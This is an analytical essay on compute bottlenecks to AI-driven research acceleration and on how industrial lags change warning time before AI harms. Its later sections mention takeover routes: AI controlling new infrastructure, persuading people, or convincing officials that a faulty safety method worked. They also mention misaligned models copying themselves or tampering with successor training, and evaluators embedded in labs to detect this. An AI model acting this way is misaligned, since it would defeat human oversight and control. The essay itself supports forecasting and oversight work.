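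xAI set the four-month record in 2024 by converting a disused appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre, which it ran partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines. A determined company can therefore build a data centre quickly if it can get the chips. The power supply is harder to speed up. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power projects completed in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. Much of that wait consists of studies and paperwork, which AI could shorten if grid operators allowed it. AI would help less with the wait for a gas turbine, because by late 2025 the main manufacturers had already sold most of their production for the next several years.

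However, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, a rate that doubles it about every nine months. The lags would start to matter if AI companies wanted chip supply to grow faster than that, or if suppliers could no longer keep up that pace.

That may happen first with memory chips. The market researcher IDC, in a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 as a result. So far AI companies have coped with the shortage by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But if they already take about half of the supply, outbidding everyone else can at most double their share, and at the current growth rate they would reach that limit in about nine months. After that, growth would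 depend on new memory plants or on getting more from each chip.

### Why more researchers might not help

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three uses of computing power inside an AI company: running experiments, running the AI systems that help with research, and training new models. A shortage in any of them could slow progress, but most of the debate concerns experiments. Researchers can't tell whether a new training method will work without testing it, and testing takes chips. Without chips for experiments, a million AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand.

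The research group Epoch AI put this argument in economic terms. Research has two inputs, labour and computing power, and the elasticity of substitution between them determines how much extra labour can raise output when computing power is fixed. If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling however much labour is added. Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software feedback loop would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

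Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which calculates the ceiling for a range of elasticities. If labour and computing power count equally today, unlimited labour can speed up software progress by at most 2^(σ / (1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The same formula gives Jones and Tonetti's ceiling on GDP. The paper also shows how much labour a company would need to reach a given speed.

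| Elasticity | Fastest possible progress | Labour needed to go 2.5 times as fast | Labour needed to go 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 14 times today's | Impossible |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 11 times | Impossible |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times | 810 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times | 7 times | 200 times |
| 1.00 | No limit | 6 times | 100 times |

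*Computing power stays fixed throughout. Davidson gives the ceilings, and the last two columns follow from the same formula.*

The elasticity makes little difference at first. At every value in the table except the lowest, progress can go two and a half times as fast with 6 to 14 times as much labour, depending on the elasticity. The rows differ much only at higher speeds, so a company could be well into an acceleration before anyone could tell which elasticity applied.

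The ceilings also depend on the assumption that labour and computing power each make up half the cost of research. If computing power made up two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 would fall from 32 to about 8.

### One dataset, two answers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the only direct estimate of how easily labour and computing power substitute for each other in AI research. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. If labour and computing power substitute easily, a company will shift towards whichever becomes cheaper. Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In the paper's simpler model, each 1% rise in the relative price of labour went with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee.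 That is an elasticity of 2.6, which would mean that a fixed supply of computing power puts no ceiling on research output.

Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes a useful experiment has to be close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't replace experiments with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.1. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

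Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that each company used for research, so they assumed, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year. In the experiments model, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which guarantees a close fit and makes the elasticity depend on how headcounts happened to move with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make this estimate badly wrong. The simpler model is fragile too. When they calculated the price of computing differently, its elasticity fell from 2.6 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 under which there is a ceiling. Wages and computing power also both rose over the decade for separate reasons, so the link between them may have little to do with companies choosing the cheaper input.

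The disagreement shows that researchers need to find out whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed, because low-compute experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale and nobody has shown publicly how quickly the necessary size of an experiment grows. Some newer theoretical work leaves the problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how well AI labour replaces human labour, and notes that its conditions do not cover shortages of computing power for experiments or training.

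### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

One argument in Davidson's reply to Epoch AI applies directly to Whitfill and Wu's experiments model, though he wrote it a few months before they published. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments of near-frontier size than it could before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument, but the number of researchers also grew enormously over those years, and their extra work may have hidden the slowdown.

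He also points out that when a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow during a software feedback loop, whereas the argument for a ceiling assumes that one stays fixed. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the frontier count, so the dispute again depends on how useful small experiments are.

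Estimates from manufacturing may not transfer either. Economists usually derive them from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software feedback loop would multiply AI labour by thousands. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would also become cleverer and faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the gain could come from choosing better experiments, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

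Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, but he bases this mainly on his own reasoning and conversations with researchers. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware, and puts its chance at 10–40%, so he considers it less likely than not.

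### Evidence from 2026

Recent progress has come more from algorithms than from chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and estimates the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* describes how such a scale can separate the two sources of progress, by combining the trend in ability with data on the computing power used to train each model. If training computing power had grown 2.6 times a year, in line with total capacity, a sixfold gain in algorithms would account for about 65% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. The post *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at 60% to 80%.

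Anthropic's disclosures from early December fit this picture. Kaplan writes that recent growth in model capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which let a model do more with the same computing power or less.

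A training run of 10^26 operations is small by the standards of these companies. It would take 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month at 40% of their peak speed, and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. A company with those resources could run many experiments at the size of its released models. This weakens the assumption in Whitfill and Wu's experiments model that the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same every year, though a large and undisclosed part of the spending pays for serving customers.

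This doesn't show that research could continue with a fixed supply of chips, because the better algorithms came from experiments that used a lot of computing power. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is consistent with his other statement, because computing power may matter less than it used to in the final training run but still matter a great deal in the months of testing before it.

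The speed-up at Anthropic raises the same difficulty. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but that finding does not cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rose by the same proportion, labour would account for only 55% of the gain, which would reduce the share METR credits to AI from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

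He infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives. You's figures show that the company's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but that steady growth would explain an acceleration only if the share going to research had also risen. If Tadepalli is right, though, much of Anthropic's speed-up came from chips that physical industry had to supply.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same formula with equal weights but reaches a more dramatic conclusion. She estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Because labour is only one of two equally weighted inputs to software, she squares that figure, so AI would have to multiply research labour by four to nine. She raises this to about ten because new ideas have become harder to find. Anthropic's staff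 informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

These figures rule out very little. If the speed-up came from labour alone, an elasticity of 0.5 is too low, because it caps progress at twice its old pace. But a labour gain of ten to twelve times fits an elasticity of 0.71, which caps progress at six times today's pace, about as well as it fits an elasticity of 1, which sets no cap. The evidence that might settle the matter isn't public. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

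Past progress may also have depended on chips because some algorithms produce large gains only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each input, makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that discovers such a method and then buys more chips will count the fourfold gain as software progress, although on its old chips it would have seen only the 1.1-fold gain.

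Davidson thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their stock of chips has grown much. His worked example gives reason for more caution. It compares two models a year apart, the later one with three times the computing power. Holding the chips constant lowers the measured gain in efficiency from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. That is a drop of a quarter in logarithms, which would lower an estimate of r, the returns to research effort, from 1.2 to 0.9, so that progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson warns that the numbers are made up, but even a modest correction could matter.

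### How far software could go alone

Suppose a company's chips stayed fixed from tomorrow and it had unlimited AI researchers. Software now improves sixfold a year while chips and staff keep growing. With r at 1.2, the lowest of three central estimates that *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* quotes (the highest is 1.9), and a ceiling of m times today's research effort, software efficiency after t years would be

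(1 + m × t × ln 6 / r)^r.

| Ceiling on research effort | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 5 | 10 | 28 |
| 6 times | 16 | 34 | 98 |
| 32 times | 106 | 241 | 718 |
| *Old trend, with chips and staff growing* | 6 | 36 | 7,776 |

*An illustration. Figures are multiples of today's software efficiency.*

With a ceiling of 6, software would pull ahead of the old trend for a year and lose that lead by the end of the second. With a ceiling of 32, it would stay ahead for nearly three and a half years. In both cases the company would get a burst of one to two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the first year, after which progress would depend increasingly on new chips. The burst would last about as long as it takes to build a chip plant, so plants already under construction when it began could open in time to extend it, but plants built in response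 to AI would mostly open after it had faded.

The estimate tends to overstate progress by assuming unlimited AI researchers on the first day, which no company would have, and to understate it by holding chips fixed. Companies would continue to receive the chips they had already ordered, and AI could design better ones for existing plants within a year or two.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a year, which is far above even the highest ceiling in the table. A gain that large would require an elasticity very close to 1, or the computing power needed per experiment to fall as fast as the software improves. Davidson and Houlden's main forecast is less extreme. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. But their measure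 of past progress includes chips as well as algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, software alone would have to improve nearly 4,000-fold to match three years of that progress. The row with a ceiling of 32 shows a 106-fold gain in the first year, or about 1.7 years of combined progress, so their main forecast is much more optimistic than this calculation.

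The result depends heavily on r. With r at 1.9 and a ceiling of 6, the two-year gain is about 118-fold instead of 34-fold, and software stays ahead of the old trend for about three years. Experiments that needed less compute would matter even more, because they would raise the ceiling as the software improved. AI companies could test this by publishing how often results from small experiments hold up in full-sized training runs. The best evidence for a low ceiling would be a company whose research slowed when its supply of chips stalled, even though its AI workforce kept growing.

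People who expect a very fast takeoff already accept that limits on chips would slow it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on improving AI capabilities. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example company, capabilities research uses 64% of computing power, so the cap would cut its share by about three-quarters. Their estimate of only a year's delay from so large a cut implies that they expect software to make up for most of the lost computing power.

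AI companies also depend on the slower economy outside them for money. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure now runs at close to $40 billion a year, and it can sustain that only while customers pay for its models or investors expect them to. Slow adoption in factories and offices could therefore limit research even if a software loop needed no new factory. The effect would be delayed, since companies commit to chips and data centres years in advance, and a rich company could keep going on borrowed money for a while.

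## How much warning time the lags give

Slow adoption could also give people longer to react, even if it left the pace of AI research unchanged. *Warning time* is the time between a recognisable sign of danger and the moment when it is too late to act. If H is the date of an irreversible harm and S is the date of the first sign that people recognise, the warning time is H − S. An industrial lag can move both dates. If it postpones the harm by h years and the sign by s years, the warning time becomes

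(H − S) + (h − s).

A lag therefore adds warning time only when it delays the harm more than it delays the sign. Signs of capability, such as an AI doing most of the research at an AI company, don't depend on industrial adoption, so s is zero for them, but faster growth in GDP or factory output does depend on it. Harms differ in the same way. A war can't be fought with weapons from automated factories until those factories exist, but a cyberattack can use existing computers.

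### A five-year lag, with dates

All the dates below are invented.

| Event | No industrial lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at one AI company | 2029 | 2029 |
| AI can carry out a cyberattack with irreversible effects | 2030 | 2030 |
| Factory output visibly speeds up | 2031 | 2036 |
| Automated factories have built an overwhelming arsenal | 2033 | 2038 |

Subtracting the dates gives the warning time for each pair of sign and harm.

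| Sign that people act on | Harm | Warning, no lag | Warning, five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research | Arsenal | 4 years | 9 years |
| Factory output speeds up | Arsenal | 2 years | 2 years |
| AI does most of the research | Cyberattack | 1 year | 1 year |
| Factory output speeds up | Cyberattack | 1 year too late | 6 years too late |

*An illustration, not a forecast.*

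Only the top row improves. The bottom row gets worse, because a government relying on industrial statistics would keep seeing normal figures for six years after the danger arrived, and might find them reassuring.

The warning time also depends on what firms do during the lag. If they spend the last two of the five years building, anyone counting construction sites would notice in 2034 and have four years' warning of the arsenal instead of two. If they spend all five years waiting for a robot hand that works, or for old plants to wear out, observers would have much less to see.

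A lag that recurs with every new plant is more helpful than one that occurs once, because it slows growth after the first visible sign. Suppose people notice automated industry at a certain size and it becomes dangerous at 32 times that size, five doublings later. If new machines start work at once, five doublings take a little over four years at Binder's rate for plants running around the clock. If each new machine waits five years before starting work, five doublings take about fourteen years. A recurring lag therefore lengthens the warning even for people who watch only factory output, while a one-off delay gives those people no extra warning.

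Some responses also depend on physical industry. Replacing vulnerable power grid equipment or building vaccine plants takes factories and construction crews, and whatever slows an attacker's build-out may slow these responses too. Such delays could use up part of the nine years in the top row.

### GDP as an alarm

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff comes from Christiano, who proposed in 2018 calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff in this sense would give an obvious economic warning. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely than not, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

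Christiano argued that a weaker version of something is easier to build, and that a weaker version of very powerful AI would have almost as much effect. The economy should therefore be changing dramatically before the most dangerous systems exist. There is some historical support for this. According to the research project AI Impacts, every doubling of world output since 3000 BC probably followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. There were probably exceptions before then, but estimates of output that far back are little more than guesses, and there have been only a few growth spurts since.

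*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that a small sector can grow extremely fast for years without affecting the total. Christiano's reply there includes a calculation that assumes AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI output equals human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1% of human output to 100%, which almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth supplies the rest. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the fastest AI growth that still produces a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

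Even a takeoff that passes the test can leave little time. If AI starts at a thousandth of world output and triples every year, it adds about 2 percentage points to growth in the third year, 5 in the fourth, 15 in the fifth and 39 in the sixth. The first one-year doubling of world output begins early in the seventh year. A government that acted once AI was adding 5 points a year would have a little over two years before that doubling began.

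Christiano later raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff to 40–50%, with nearly all of that probability on cases close to the boundary between fast and slow. He expected growth to be slowed by shortages of computers and other capital, and by tasks that still needed people. A fast takeoff would be more likely if companies used most of their AI for AI research, since little of it would reach the rest of the economy until late.

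Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, went further in 2020 and argued that GDP is the wrong thing to watch. The *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, is what matters in Kokotajlo's view, and it could easily come before growth speeds up. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth using as a political strategist but would be too expensive to replace millions of workers. An AI, or a group using one, also doesn't need to run the economy to win. It may only need to neutralise its opponents, for instance by convincing officials that a faulty safety method had worked. Rival governments might also keep their best systems for their own use and out of the wider economy.

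Kokotajlo cited the European empires as a precedent, since they controlled most of the Americas and the world's oceans by 1700, long before the Industrial Revolution raised world growth. Christiano answered that growth in the leading countries was already unusually fast by then. Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, up from 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent was weaker than it had seemed and that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output, but kept the main conclusion.

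The two still disagreed about the order of events. Christiano expects developers to bring AI products to market much faster than past inventions, so that each generation affects the economy before a much better one arrives. That is plausible for software, given how quickly OpenAI's researchers took up coding agents. It is much less plausible for factories, where the plants that adopted AI mostly became less productive at first. If many firms went through that dip together, growth could fall just as AI was becoming more dangerous.

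GDP is a poor alarm because the point of no return could come before growth accelerates, and people who wait for the acceleration would then act too late. Kokotajlo would instead judge takeoff by what affects our chances of a good outcome, such as whether small failures come before catastrophic ones and how many people are already worried.

Davidson has suggested measuring takeoff by the share of jobs AI can do, weighted by their economic value. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that his model took about three years to go from 20% to 100%, with clearly superhuman AI within another year, though the real interval could be very different. The measure counts jobs AI could do, whether or not it is doing them, so a five-year lag in factories would not change when AI reaches 20%. But somebody has to test AI on a fifth of the world's jobs, many of which no benchmark covers.

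### Time to adapt, or a growing stock of unused capability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that slow diffusion is good for safety because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. They also argue that harm comes mainly from deployment, so each new use brings mistakes small enough for regulators to learn from. Automated trading seems to have contributed to the 2010 "Flash Crash" on American stock markets, and exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading. Steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies went through periods of competing at the expense of safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. These are good examples, but in each case society could survive the first accidents.

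Others worry that a lag hides progress, because AI keeps improving while factories wait and the gap widens between what AI can do and what it is used for. Suppose AI's usefulness in a plant doubles every year. A plant that upgrades annually has to absorb one doubling at a time and can learn from each year's mistakes, while one that waits five years has to absorb a 32-fold change at once, with no experience of the stages in between. Kokotajlo described a similar scenario for the whole economy, in which robots and self-driving cars take several years to put to work, AI research speeds up in the meantime, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. Takeoff would then look sudden on Christiano's test even though AI had improved gradually.

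Which of these happens depends largely on why firms are waiting. If each owner waits for its own old plant to wear out, adoption spreads over many years and the Narayanan and Kapoor picture is about right. If they are all waiting for the same thing, such as a change in the law or the first robot worth buying, they may all adopt at about the same time. This happened with electric cars, which very different countries started using within a few years of each other.

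The supply of machines would still limit a burst of adoption in physical industry. Factories install about half a million industrial robots a year, and no law could raise that to fifty million the following year. Sudden deployment is a greater danger where the hardware is already in place. Companies can update phones, office computers, cars and drones overnight, so an AI could be controlling them within a week of getting permission.

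Regulators who spend the lag years learning from today's systems may find that the first AI to run a refinery behaves quite differently, so what they learned may not apply. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that cautious operators would still test it on small jobs first. They probably would in a refinery, but they might not in an arms race.

### Takeovers and rivals

The lag is most useful against harms that need new industry, and these may include some of the worst. Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion points out that many of the ways AI could overthrow humanity involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. An AI would find it harder to keep power if it depended on human workers to run the power stations and make its chips. On that view, each year of delay in building robot factories gives people another year in which they can still shut the AI down.

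Industrial lags don't delay every route, though. An AI that persuaded or paid people to help it could use existing factories. So could a government that used AI to seize power, and it would already have an army. These routes are probably harder than they seem.

The lag also has to apply to everyone. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A lead of d years means 2^(d/T) times the production, where T is the doubling time, so a two-year lead means only about 1.6 times the production if output doubles every three years. But with yearly doubling, a country that started five years after its rival would have a thirty-second of the rival's automated capacity, and that ratio would hold for as long as both grew at the same rate. A government that imposed a long lag on its own industry would gain time to prepare for its own factories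 but have less time to prepare for its rival's.

The disadvantage would not appear at once, because automated industry would start from almost nothing. For the first few years, most of both countries' output would come from ordinary factories. A government that monitored its rival's building sites and machine tool orders would have some of those years to change course.

### Who would see the early signs

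If signs of capability are the ones that gain lead time, the benefit depends on whether anyone outside the AI companies sees them. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to a sudden jump in ability, but they say that the companies are best placed to track it and may be reluctant to share what they find. The public release of a model is a late sign. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks could arise while a company is still using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training.

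Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

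Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of the speed-up at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but not most of the evidence. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers learned that there was a speed-up, but had to trust METR on its size.

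Evaluators and companies can also disagree about whether a sign has appeared. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and although the company thought this more likely too high than too low, it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

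In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, about sixteen weeks after mid-July. That delay matters little against nine years of warning, but it would use up almost a third of a one-year warning. Without the outside review, the public might not have heard about the doubt at all.

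Access at OpenAI is narrower. On 16 November the company signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safety training or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Under the terms OpenAI set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also negotiated the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

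Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The length of the pilots matters as much for warning time as the depth of access they give. If AI research at OpenAI began to accelerate sharply a month after the last assessor left, again only the company would know.

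*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. The escalation procedure deserves more attention than it gets, because published reports reach everyone slowly, after the company has reviewed them for secrets, and an evaluator who saw something alarming would want to tell a government that week.

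### Recognising a sign in time

People also have to recognise a sign, and the record of AI forecasts suggests they may do so late. Sarma and colleagues report that over the past five years expert forecasts of AGI moved from the middle of the century towards the near term, and that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power shifted in the same direction. Under some definitions of AGI, including some that cover robotics, the expected wait fell from 50 years to five. A well-judged forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so a shift this large and consistent suggests that people had underestimated the pace of progress. The new dates could be wrong too, because forecasters have few settled predictions to check their methods against.

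The tests that might reveal a warning sign also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions sometimes leak into training data. A government that chose one benchmark as its warning signal at the start of a five-year industrial lag would probably have to replace it twice before the lag ended.

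Expectations about the lag itself are just as unsettled. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Taken literally, that is a lag of 69 years. The same two questions implied a lag of 104 years the year before. Answers also shift by ten to fifteen years with the wording of the question, so neither figure is a reliable basis for planning.

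Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signs should trigger a change of plan, and basing each response on the evidence relevant to it. Help for displaced workers can wait until job losses appear, because that harm arrives with adoption, but security measures should depend on what AI can do rather than on its economic effects. The paper's examples of triggers are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. OpenAI already says its systems can handle research tasks of a few days, so the first trigger may not be far off. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. In the timeline above, the entire warning period before a cyberattack could fall between two annual reviews.
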